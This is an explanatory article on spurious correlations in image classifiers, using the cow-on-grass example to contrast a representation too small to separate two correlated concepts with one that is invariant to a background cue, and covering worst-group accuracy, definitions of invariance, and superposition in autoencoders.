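# Confounded concepts in classifiers: why limited capacity is not the same as invariance

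## Why might a classifier mistake grass for a cow?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "cow" or "no cow". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic using adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. Engineers train the network on photographs that people have already labelled, using a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels, without giving it a definition of a cow. If most of the cows in those photographs stand in pastures, the network can match the labels almost equally well by responding to the animal, the grass, or a blend of the two.

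A classifier's earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called the representation, and its final layer weighs those numbers to produce a decision. If the representation lacks the room or precision to keep "cow" and "grass" apart, no later layer can fully separate them. A different representation may have learned to leave out the grass, so that its numbers stay the same when the same cow moves from a meadow to a beach. This property is called invariance. A network too small to store inessential detail may or may not be invariant, and working out which requires defining some terms that people in the field use loosely.

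### Core features, spurious cues and confounding

A core feature is a property that makes the label true, such as the shape of the cow. A spurious cue is a property that occurs with the label in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere, such as grass. Cow and grass are confounded concepts when they occur together so often in the data that a classifier treats evidence for one as evidence for the other.

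Statisticians use "confounder" more strictly, for a third factor that causes two others and so makes them rise and fall together, as hot weather may do with ice-cream sales and burglaries. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, recommend keeping the word for that causal sense and using "shortcut" for a model's reliance on a spurious cue. They also separate correlations that exist in the world from correlations that sampling introduces. Waterbirds spend more time near water, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of how the pictures were collected. Better sampling would remove the link between the signature and waterbirds, but waterbirds would still tend to appear near water and most cows would still appear on grass.

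Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. For a program that sorts photographs by habitat, grass is the core feature and the cow is spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. More of the papers objected that the correlation fails to carry over to new data (126) or that it has no bearing on the task (104), and both objections apply to using grass to identify cows.

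Ordinary training does not address either one. Its name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the network f that makes the average error on the training data as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its label, n the number of images, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. The formula has no separate term for the background. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that ERM will favour a cue that correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the core feature.

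### Three meanings of "capacity"

Capacity is how much a model can represent, and the word covers at least three quantities.

A classifier's capacity can mean three things. The first is its parameter count. ResNet-50, a standard image network used in many of this field's experiments, has about 25 million parameters. The second is the width of the representation, meaning how many numbers reach the final layer, which is 2,048 in ResNet-50. The third is a limit on how many bits of information about the image the representation may carry, whatever its width. Researchers can impose this limit by adding noise to the representation or by penalizing the information in it during training. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) combines a limit of this kind with a separate requirement of invariance.

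A network's parameter count, the width of its representation and the amount of information that representation carries can vary independently. A network with a billion parameters can reduce every image to two numbers before classifying it. A representation of 2,048 very noisy numbers may carry less information than one of ten precise numbers. So a finding about networks with few parameters may not hold for narrow representations, and neither kind of finding establishes what limiting the information would do.

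### Cows on the beach

The cow example became well known largely through *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Its opening figure shows three photographs of cows, each with the top five labels from Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in an alpine pasture, the first three labels were "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, the labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of which names an animal. The labels for another seaside photograph included "mammal", at 0.96, but not "cow".

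The figure is an illustration and only weak evidence, because three photographs are too few to estimate an error rate. None of them shows a pasture without a cow, so we can't tell whether the classifier would label grass alone "cow".

The paper's measurements are of other animals, photographed by camera traps. Biologists leave these cameras in one place, and they fire when something warm or moving passes, so each camera photographs nearly the same background every time. Beery and colleagues took 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a network, Inception-v3, on images from ten of them. They then tested it on images taken at the same ten locations on other days and on images from nine new locations. Excluding empty frames, the network chose the wrong animal in 19.06% of images from the familiar locations and 41.04% from the new ones. The mix of species was similar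 in the two test sets, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the background. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal and trained on the crops, errors fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping helped at both, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Some of the remaining gap may come from the scenery left in the crops, but new sites also differ in lighting, camera and angle of view. Training on more pictures from the same sites raised accuracy at new locations only slightly, from 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped images to 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) attributes the drop largely to models exploiting the fixed backgrounds. That is reasonable, but the experiment did not vary the background by itself.

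Recognition at new sites has improved since, at least within a region. Fergus tested three related models on 1,850 British camera-trap images from contributors whose pictures did not overlap with the training archive, and all three labelled about 90% correctly. Such systems now usually find the animal first and classify only the part of the image that contains it. Accuracy can still fall when a model is used in a more distant region. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to African camera-trap pictures and measured 84.77% accuracy there, against 16.17% on the American pictures from Beery and colleagues' study. The two continents differ in species as well as scenery, so this drop doesn't measure reliance on background either.

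### Cows, camels and a mistaken citation

The best-known version of this story is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Someone collects pictures of cows, mostly in green pastures, and of camels, mostly in deserts, and trains a network to tell the animals apart. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it reached a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

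Arjovsky and colleagues then suppose that the pictures come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand in pastures, against 90% in the other's. Each collection is an environment, a part of the data gathered under its own conditions. The difference matters for any remedy because it is a sign that the link between cows and green backgrounds is not stable. Standard practice hides this difference by pooling and shuffling the data, so two collections with equal numbers of cows become one with 85% of its cows on pasture.

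The cow-and-camel story is a thought experiment, but later papers often present it as a real experiment. Beery and colleagues trained no cow-and-camel classifier, and their study includes no camels. Ahuja and colleagues nevertheless write that Beery and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify camels and cows, and a footnote in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) gives the same source for a camel-and-cow model. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) wrongly describes the network as one that Arjovsky and colleagues trained and analysed. The confusion probably began because the sentence that introduces the thought experiment cites Beery and colleagues. The journal version of Bell and Wang's survey, from 2026, still credits the classifier to Beery and colleagues "via" Arjovsky and colleagues.

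The worry is still reasonable despite the mistake, but neither paper gives an error rate for a network that confuses cows with their surroundings, so anyone who wants numbers has to look elsewhere or construct a case.

### A thousand photographs

Such a case needs only four groups of images. Suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs and the task is to decide whether each one contains a cow. Now consider a rule that ignores animals and outputs "cow" whenever there is grass.

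| Group | Images | Output of the grass rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | cow | 450 |
| Cow on sand | 50 | no cow | 0 |
| Grass without a cow | 50 | cow | 0 |
| Sand without a cow | 450 | no cow | 450 |

The rule is right on 900 of 1,000 images, so its average accuracy is 90%. It gets all 100 conflicting images wrong, where the cue and label don't follow the usual pattern. A new test set with the same proportions would also give an average of 90% and hide this failure.

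A perfect reading of the cow's shape would score 100%, so ERM would favor it. But real readings contain errors, because some cows are far away or half hidden behind a fence. Suppose that the network recognizes grass without error but reads shape correctly in only 88% of the images in each of the four groups. Among the 500 grass images, the shape reading is then "no cow" 98 times, for 54 missed cows and 44 scenes that really are empty. So even when the shape reading on grass is "no cow", a cow is slightly more likely than not. The same holds in reverse for sand. The network therefore makes the fewest errors on these 1,000 images by predicting "cow" for all grass and "no cow" for all sand, and the shape reading never changes a decision even though it carries real information.

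If the shape reading is right 96% of the time, the same disagreement covers 18 missed cows and 48 empty scenes, so the classifier does better to side with the shape. Shape becomes the better guide once its accuracy passes 90%, the accuracy of the grass rule. One reason models tend to learn shortcuts, according to Steinmann and colleagues, is that the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. They add that training also tends to favour whatever is easier to learn, which could lead a model to use grass even where shape is perfectly reliable.

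Average accuracy hides all this, so researchers also compute accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue and report the lowest figure. That is worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct images in g ÷ all images in g)

The grass rule's accuracies on the four groups are 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A rule that uses only the shape reading, which is correct 88% of the time, has an average and worst-group accuracy of 88%. The grass rule's average is two points higher even though it gets every example wrong in two of the groups.

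To define the groups for this measure, someone must already suspect the cue. The estimates are also rough when a group is small. With 50 photographs of cows on sand, one photograph changes that group's accuracy by two percentage points.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two data sets with this four-group structure recur in this research. One is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so it has enough examples of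 the rare combinations to measure a classifier's accuracy on them.

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for many facial attributes. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour, blond or dark, as the label and gender as the spurious cue. Blond men are the rare group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, while the dark-haired faces are split fairly evenly between men and women.

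Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, with 60.0% on the worst group, and 94.8% on CelebA, with 41.1% on the worst group. A classifier that used only the misleading cue, such as grass, would have scored zero on its worst group, so these networks did not rely on the cue alone. They had enough parameters to fit at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, including the rare groups where the cue conflicts with the label, but they still misclassified many new images from those groups.

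## How does being unable to separate two concepts differ from being invariant to one?

Test accuracies like these don't show whether a network's representation blended the bird with the background, or whether it kept them separate but the final layer gave the background too much weight. The 1,000 cow photographs are a simple enough case that we can work through the possibilities by hand.

### Four representations of the same photographs

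Let c be +1 if a photograph contains a cow and −1 if it doesn't, and let g be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Assume for now that the network's earlier layers detect both properties without error. The representation passed to the final layer could then contain both values, their sum c + g, only g, or only c. The accuracies below are the best that a fixed rule in the final layer could achieve with each of these representations.

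| Representation | Cow on grass (450) | Cow on sand (50) | Grass without a cow (50) | Sand without a cow (450) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values | (+1, +1) | (+1, −1) | (−1, +1) | (−1, −1) | 100% | 100% |
| Sum | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 95% | 0% |
| Grass only | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 90% | 0% |
| Cow only | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 100% | 100% |

With the sum, a cow on sand and an empty pasture both become 0, and no later layer can tell them apart. A fixed rule has to give all 100 of these images the same label, so it mislabels either the 50 empty pastures or the 50 cows on sand. Tossing a coin at 0 would spread the errors over both groups, but the average accuracy would still be 95%. A network with room for only one number could still do well in training with the sum, because cows and grass are usually both present or both absent.

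The cow-only representation also gives different photographs the same number, since a cow is +1 on either background. But it ignores only the background, which has no bearing on the label, whereas the sum gives the same number to two scenes with opposite labels.

The sum also responds to grass. If a cow moves from a meadow to a beach, c stays at +1 but the sum falls from +2 to 0. If sand replaces the grass in an empty scene, the sum falls from 0 to −2. So the sum distinguishes fewer cases than the pair of values does, but it isn't invariant to grass.

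A later layer that applies a rule h to the sum can't repair this. For grass to have no effect on the output in scenes with a cow, h(+2) must equal h(0). For it to have no effect in scenes without one, h(0) must equal h(−2). All three outputs are then the same, so the classifier gives every photograph one label. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove a general version for models with discrete variables. If every input to a classifier depends causally on the cue, then in almost all such models only constant functions are invariant. The exceptions rely on coincidences. In one of their examples, the cue adds 0 or 2 to a number, and the rule checks only whether the number is odd or even. That rule fails for c + g because the cow and the grass each change the sum by 2, so the output wouldn't depend on the cow either.

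### Four definitions of invariance

Researchers use "invariant" for at least four different requirements. Below, X is the image, Y its label, G its background and E the environment it comes from. R(X) is either the network's representation of the image or its final output. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

- **Independence from the cue:** R(X) ⊥ G. Each value of R is equally common among grass photographs and sand photographs.
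- **Independence given the label:** R(X) ⊥ G | Y. Among photographs with cows, each value of R is equally common on grass and on sand, and the same holds among photographs without cows.
- **Stability across environments:** Y ⊥ E | R(X). A given value of R goes with the same chance of a cow in every environment.
- **Counterfactual invariance:** R(X(g)) = R(X(g′)). X(g) is the photograph as it would have looked with background g and everything else unchanged, and R has the same value for every background.

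The last definition comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). The two kinds of independence also appear in research on fairness, where G is a person's sex or race. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) discusses them alongside a third fairness criterion, that a score should mean the same thing in every group. Stability across environments has the same form as this third criterion, with environments as the groups. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) uses it to define an invariant representation. Arjovsky and colleagues use a similar definition, which requires the same final layer to be the best one in every environment.

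The four representations fare differently under these definitions, as does a constant that ignores the image.

| Representation | Independent of grass | Independent given the label | Stable across environments | Counterfactually invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sum | No | No | Depends on the environments | No |
| Grass only | No | No | No, if its link to cows varies | No |
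| Cow only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | Yes | Yes | Yes, if cows are equally common | Yes |

Stability is the most lenient of the four here. The pair of values is stable even though it records the background in full, because c determines the label everywhere and g adds nothing to the prediction. Slavutsky and Blei note that a representation can carry extra information about the environment without predicting any worse. They call a representation minimal if one can compute it from every other equally good representation, so c is minimal and the pair is not.

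Whether the sum passes depends on how the environments differ. Suppose a second country supplies 480 photographs of cows on grass, 20 of cows on sand, 20 of empty pastures and 480 of empty sand. Grass now indicates a cow 96% of the time instead of 90%, so the grass-only representation fails. But a sum of 0 still means a cow half the time, so the sum passes. If the second country instead supplied 50 photographs of empty pastures and 450 of empty sand, with the same cow photographs, a sum of 0 would mean a cow in only 20 cases out of 70, and the sum would fail. A merged representation can therefore pass even when the correlation between grass and cows differs between environments.

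In some problems no useful representation is stable. Slavutsky and Blei give the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, with each hospital as an environment. If the hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, the same image can have different correct labels, and in general no encoding of the X-ray will remove the label's dependence on the hospital.

### Why independence from grass is the wrong target

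Independence from the cue sounds like the natural meaning of "ignoring the grass", but a perfect cow detector fails it. Half of the photographs show grass, so before seeing the detector's output one has a full bit of uncertainty about the background. After the output "cow", the chance of grass is 90%, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The same amount remains after "no cow", so the detector's output and the grass share about 0.53 bits of information. They do so because cows and grass occur together, even though the detector doesn't use grass.

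*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) makes the same point with fruit. From a number that encodes only a banana's shape, you can still infer that the fruit is probably yellow. The paper instead measures how much a representation reveals about the other factors once its own factor is known. This is zero for the cow-only representation. The sum reveals 0.47 bits about the grass, as much as g itself does, because anyone who knows that a cow is present can read the background from the sum, which is +2 for grass and 0 for sand.

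Forcing a classifier to be independent of grass would also cause errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove a lower limit on these errors in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. An independent classifier must label the same share r of photographs "cow" on both backgrounds. Cows appear in 90% of the grass photographs and 10% of the sand photographs, so the error rate is at least |0.9 − r| on grass and |r − 0.1| on sand. These rates add up to at least 0.8 for any r. Since the backgrounds are equally common, average accuracy can't exceed 60%.

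One classifier that reaches 60% labels every grass photograph correctly and calls 400 of the 450 empty sand photographs cows. It can distribute its errors this way only by using the background, so it relies on the cue to make its predictions independent of it. A classifier that used only c could achieve independence only by giving up all information about cows. Smola and Smola prove more generally that when the label is more common in one group than in the other, a score that satisfies both kinds of independence has no predictive value. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a related result: if environments contain different shares of each label, matching the distribution of a representation across them sets a lower bound on the combined error.

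Independence from the cue is right in some problems, and Veitch and colleagues show that this depends on the causal structure. If the label causes the input, as a cow in a field causes cow-shaped pixels, a counterfactually invariant predictor is independent of the cue given the label. In other problems the input causes the label, as the text of a product review causes readers to vote it helpful. When a hidden common cause also links the cue to the label in these problems, the predictor is independent of the cue without conditioning on the label.

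It is open to dispute which case covers image classification. In the dialogue that closes Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one character argues that the image is the cause, since a person looks at the pixels and then writes the label. That still wouldn't justify requiring independence for the cow photographs, because the theorem assumes that the part of the image the cue doesn't affect is also statistically unrelated to the cue, and cow shapes are related to grass. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards more information than it needs to in such a case.

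They also compared the two penalties on text. They altered common words such as "the" in Amazon clothing reviews to carry an artificial cue, trained BERT, a language model, to predict the review scores, and then switched the cue in each test review. Penalizing dependence on the cue given the label reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%. Penalizing dependence without conditioning on the label reduced it to no lower than 2.8%, and the good results from that penalty came with very low accuracy on ordinary reviews.

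### From averages to single photographs

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) derives a practical benefit of independence given the label. If the chance of each output depends only on the label, average accuracy depends only on those chances and on how common each label is, so changing the frequency of grass does not affect it. Suppose the usual pattern is reversed, so that 450 cows stand on sand and 450 pastures are empty. The imperfect shape reading, which is right in 88% of the images in every group, is still right 88% of the time. The grass rule's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, and the sum's accuracy, with 0 counted as a cow, falls from 95% to 55%.

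But equal error rates don't make the output equally reliable on both backgrounds. In the original photographs, a shape reading of "cow" is right 396 times out of 402 on grass but only 44 times out of 98 on sand. Smola and Smola show that when cows are more common on one background, only a perfect score can have both equal error rates and equal reliability.

Independence given the label is also weaker than counterfactual invariance, because it constrains groups of photographs rather than individual ones. Suppose half of the cows on each background are brown and half are white, and a classifier answers "cow" for brown cows only on grass and for white cows only on sand. It recognizes half of the cows on each background, so it satisfies the condition, yet its answer for every cow changes when the background changes. Fawkes and Evans prove that counterfactual invariance implies certain independence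 conditions, but that no set of such conditions bounds how often an output stays the same when the cue changes. This is a reason to be cautious about the independence conditions, although enforcing the right one did make predictions steadier in the review experiment.

The counterfactual definition is hard to apply because nobody has a second photograph of the same moment with a different background, so someone has to make or approximate one. They also have to decide what stays fixed. Gershman, in *Lecture 15* of a Harvard course, notes that one could see a pasture as a cause of the cow's presence, since cows go where they can graze. If the pasture turned to sand, the cow might leave. For the cow classifier, the relevant comparison keeps the animal in place and changes only its surroundings. Some researchers relax the definition, and *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists versions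 that require only the distribution of outputs to stay the same.

### Invariant representations and invariant predictions

A network can encode grass without using it. From the representation with both values, the final layer can compute the score c + a·g, where a is the weight given to grass, and answer "cow" when the score is above zero.

With a = 0, the score is c, so the prediction is invariant to the background even though the representation is not. With a = 0.5, a cow scores 1.5 on grass and 0.5 on sand, while an empty scene scores −0.5 on grass and −1.5 on sand, so the background changes the score but not the label. With a = 1, the score is the sum, and a cow on sand and an empty pasture tie at 0. With a = 2, the cow on sand scores −1 and the empty pasture scores +1, so the classifier follows the grass rule. These classifiers all share one representation, but their behavior ranges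 from complete invariance to complete reliance on grass.

Gershman describes the geometry that makes an invariant prediction possible. In the pair of values, adding a cow is a step of (+2, 0) on both grass and sand, and changing the background moves the point at right angles to that step, so one dividing line works on both backgrounds. In the sum, adding a cow is also a step of +2 on either background, but changing the background moves the point along the same line. The cut-off between cows and empty scenes is then +1 on grass and −1 on sand, so no single cut-off works on both. Brains may use the pair's arrangement. In an experiment that Gershman recounts, monkeys learned a task whose rewards switched with context, and the activity patterns for the two contexts in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus were roughly shifted copies of each other.

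An invariant representation is a stronger guarantee than invariant predictions, because every final layer built on it gives invariant predictions. If the representation still encodes grass, retraining the final layer on another set of pasture photographs could make the classifier rely on grass again.

Reliance in the prediction can be a matter of degree. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing which algorithm to run on a given problem, averages a predictor's output over the spurious cue while holding the core feature fixed. Any variation around that average is reliance. When the cue has no remaining relation to the correct answer in the place where people use the predictor, the squared error splits into two parts:

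total error = error of the averaged output + variation caused by the cue

In the cow example, suppose the output is (c + g)/2, the correct answer is +1 for a cow and −1 for an empty scene, and all four kinds of photograph are equally common. A cow gets an output of 1 on grass and 0 on sand, so the squared errors are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. Averaging a cow's output over the two backgrounds gives 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. The other 0.25 comes from the response to grass, so removing that response would halve the error here. The figures for empty scenes are the same. This split doesn't apply to the original 1,000 photographs if the shape reading is noisy, because grass then adds real information about the label.

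### Constant outputs and blindness

A classifier that labels every photograph "cow" is invariant to grass, and to everything else. It is right half the time, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Training can produce such a classifier if it penalizes non-invariance too strongly. Veitch and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "not" as the spurious cue, and a strong enough penalty made the model give every pair the same label. In a less extreme case, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) constructs data in which many directions in the input are invariant but carry no information about the label, and so scores each direction on both invariance and predictive power. It is therefore hard to judge a classifier by its invariance without also knowing its accuracy.

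A model may also be invariant because it can't register the cue at all. Arjovsky and colleagues colored handwritten digits red or green and set the task of telling low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit could give at most 75% accuracy. Color matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. A network trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) on the colored images had 17.1% accuracy on the test. The same kind of network trained on grayscale copies had 73.0%, close to the limit.

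The grayscale network is invariant to color because it receives no color information, and it loses nothing it needs. A network that has only the sum of cow and grass can't tell them apart, but it still responds to both. Making a network invariant by removing a cue requires someone to know the cue in advance and remove every trace of it. Zhao and Gordon warn that a classifier can remain biased after losing access to a sensitive attribute, because other inputs may be correlated with it. Color was the entire cue in the digit images, but a black-and-white photograph of a pasture still shows the texture of the grass, and often a fence.

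## Why does a representation with too little room merge correlated concepts?

The sum c + g is one of several possible codes. Training tends to produce it when a network has to store both properties in a single number and reconstruct both from it.

### One number for two properties

The simplest network that does this is an autoencoder. It compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers, called the code, and then approximately reconstructs the input from the code. Training reduces the average squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. Here the input is the pair (c, g) and the code is one number. Suppose for now that the autoencoder is linear, meaning that both steps only multiply numbers by fixed weights and add the results.

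Half of the 1,000 photographs contain a cow and half show grass, so c and g each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their product is +1 in the 900 images that follow the usual pattern and −1 in the 100 conflicting images, so it averages 0.8. This is the correlation between cow and grass, and the covariance matrix of the data is

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch, which equals the variance of the data along that direction. Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (1.8, 1.8), so the direction "cow plus grass" has an eigenvalue of 1.8. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2), so "cow minus grass" has an eigenvalue of 0.2. The total variance is 2, and 90% of it lies along "cow plus grass".

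Statisticians call these directions principal components. A linear autoencoder with room for m numbers minimizes its error by keeping the m components with the largest eigenvalues, and that error is the sum of the eigenvalues it drops. In the cow example, the autoencoder keeps the sum and has an error of 0.2. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) starts from this classical result to explain how correlated features come to share directions.

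We can check the figure by counting. The best reconstruction from c + g estimates each property as half the sum. In 900 images c and g are equal, so the reconstruction is exact. In the 100 conflicting images the sum is 0, so both properties are reconstructed as 0 and the squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. The average error over all 1,000 images is therefore 0.2.

Keeping only the cow reproduces c perfectly, but the grass then has to be estimated from c. The best estimate is 0.8c, which is off by 0.2 in 900 images and by 1.8 in the other 100. The average squared error is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36.

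| Code | Error about the cow | Error about the grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Cow only | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Grass only | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A loss that rewards reconstruction therefore favours the merged code, even though that code can't distinguish a cow on sand from an empty pasture. The sum is better for any correlation ρ between 0 and 1, not just 0.8, because its error is 1 − ρ, while the error of the cow-only code is 1 − ρ², or (1 − ρ)(1 + ρ). If the correlation is negative, the best code is the difference c − g.

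Giving errors about the cow more weight reduces the mixing but doesn't end it. If they count ten times as much as errors about the grass, the best single number is roughly c + 0.08g. The share of grass shrinks further as this weight grows, but it reaches zero only when errors about the grass don't count at all.

The merged code also depends on the pattern in the training data. If the pattern reversed, so that 900 of the 1,000 images were conflicting, the sum's error would rise from 0.2 to 1.8, and half of that error would be in reproducing the cow. The cow-only code would guess the grass badly but still reproduce the cow exactly. Prieto and colleagues note that overlap between features helps less on test samples whose correlations differ from those in training.

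A single number can still take a different value for each of the four kinds of photograph. The score c + 0.5g from the previous section does this, so a nonlinear decoder could recover both properties from it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a limit on width limits the number of distinguishable messages only once the precision of each number is specified. If noise leaves room for only three distinct levels, at least two of the four kinds of photograph must share one. A linear decoder can't use the extra levels anyway. Its error with c + 0.5g is 0.22, slightly more than with the sum, so linear training would still move towards equal weights.

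### Superposition and collapse

Most networks contain nonlinear steps, which can sometimes separate features that a linear decoder can't. Superposition is the storage of more features than a representation has dimensions, using directions that overlap. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with two independent features, each of which is 1 in a small fraction of inputs and 0 in the rest. Both are stored in a single number, the first feature minus the second. A ReLU, a common nonlinear step, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Applying it to the stored number recovers the first feature, and applying it to that number's negative recovers the second.

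This code fails only when both features are present, because they then cancel. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, both occur in 0.25%, and the total squared error is 0.005. A code that stores the first feature and always treats the second as absent has an error of 0.05. The best linear decoder recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Superposition works well for features that seldom occur together, so it is badly suited to confounded concepts such as cow and grass. If presence is 1 and absence is 0, the two cancel in all 450 photographs of cows on grass, and the decoder returns "no cow, no grass". The average error is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing one half for both properties in every image and 0.05 for storing their sum.

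In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied features that are both rare and correlated. They trained autoencoders with a ReLU at the output to reconstruct a list of artificial features from a smaller number of dimensions. Each feature was either zero or a random value between 0 and 1. To correlate two features, the researchers made them both zero or both nonzero, but chose their nonzero values independently.

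With two pairs of correlated features and two dimensions, training put the members of each pair at right angles, so they didn't interfere with each other. Features from different pairs shared dimensions instead. A larger network with two sets of ten correlated features and ten dimensions also put the features within each set at right angles. Three pairs couldn't be arranged this way in two dimensions, and the members of each pair ended up pointing in similar but distinct directions.

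When the network had too little room even for that, it merged the two features, a and b, by keeping (a + b)/√2 and dropping (a − b)/√2. If a is cow and b is grass, these are the cow-plus-grass and cow-minus-grass directions.

The number of pairs that collapsed depended on how often the features were present. When each feature appeared in less than about 5% of inputs, all three pairs stayed side by side. One pair collapsed at frequencies of roughly 5% to 15%, two at 15% to 20%, and all three at 25% to 50%. Above that, the network behaved much like a linear one. A likely reason is that more common features from different pairs are present together more often, so they interfere more. Stronger correlation doesn't explain the change, because the way the researchers generated the data implies that the correlation within a pair falls from about 0.74 at a frequency of 5% to 0.6 at 50%.

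Cow and grass each appear in half of the photographs, which puts them at the end of this range where pairs collapse. The comparison is loose, though, because the paired features in Elhage and colleagues' data always appeared together, so a collapsed pair lost only the relative strength of its two features. The photographs include cows without grass and grass without cows, and the same collapse makes these two kinds of conflicting image indistinguishable.

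Prieto and colleagues found a similar transition with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, like those between the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU learned the same principal components as a linear one. With six to ten, it stored the features as opposing pairs and used the ReLU to separate them. With 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

They then trained autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. At 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Sharing directions among correlated features takes smaller weights than storing each one at full strength, so the penalty has some of the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

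Prieto and colleagues regard this kind of overlap as useful, because "December" makes "Christmas" more likely and so helps to rebuild it. Grass likewise helps to rebuild the cow, on average. In the word data, a few directions account for most of the variation, so the autoencoder loses fairly little by dropping the rest. In the cow data, the dropped direction also holds only 10% of the variance, but it is the only one that separates a cow on sand from an empty pasture.

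Features can also share a direction without being correlated. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for two independent features in one dimension. When both features are important and usually present, and the network has no constant term to account for their average level, the best weights can be nearly equal, as they are in the sum. Shi and colleagues also review experiments in which networks had a dimension available for every feature, yet random starting weights led several features to the same neuron and training left them there. So a mixture of two concepts doesn't prove that the network was short of room.

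### How training divides the dimensions

The cow example has only two features, but a real representation may have to divide its width among thousands. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a budget. They use "capacity" for the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives, which is a share of the representation's width and differs from a parameter count or a limit on information. If wᵢ is the direction that stores feature i, then

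capacity of feature i = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The dot product wᵢ · wⱼ is zero when two directions are at right angles and grows as they overlap. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, and the features' capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. In the cow-only code, the cow has a capacity of 1 and the grass has 0. In the code that stores their sum, each has ½. The total is 1 in both codes, so it doesn't show whether a representation merged two concepts or left one out.

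In Scherlis and colleagues' model, the best allocation gives each of the most important features its own dimension, has moderately important features share dimensions, and leaves the least important unrepresented. At this allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares. A feature gets a whole dimension if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than that amount, and gets none if more capacity would never reduce the loss by that much.

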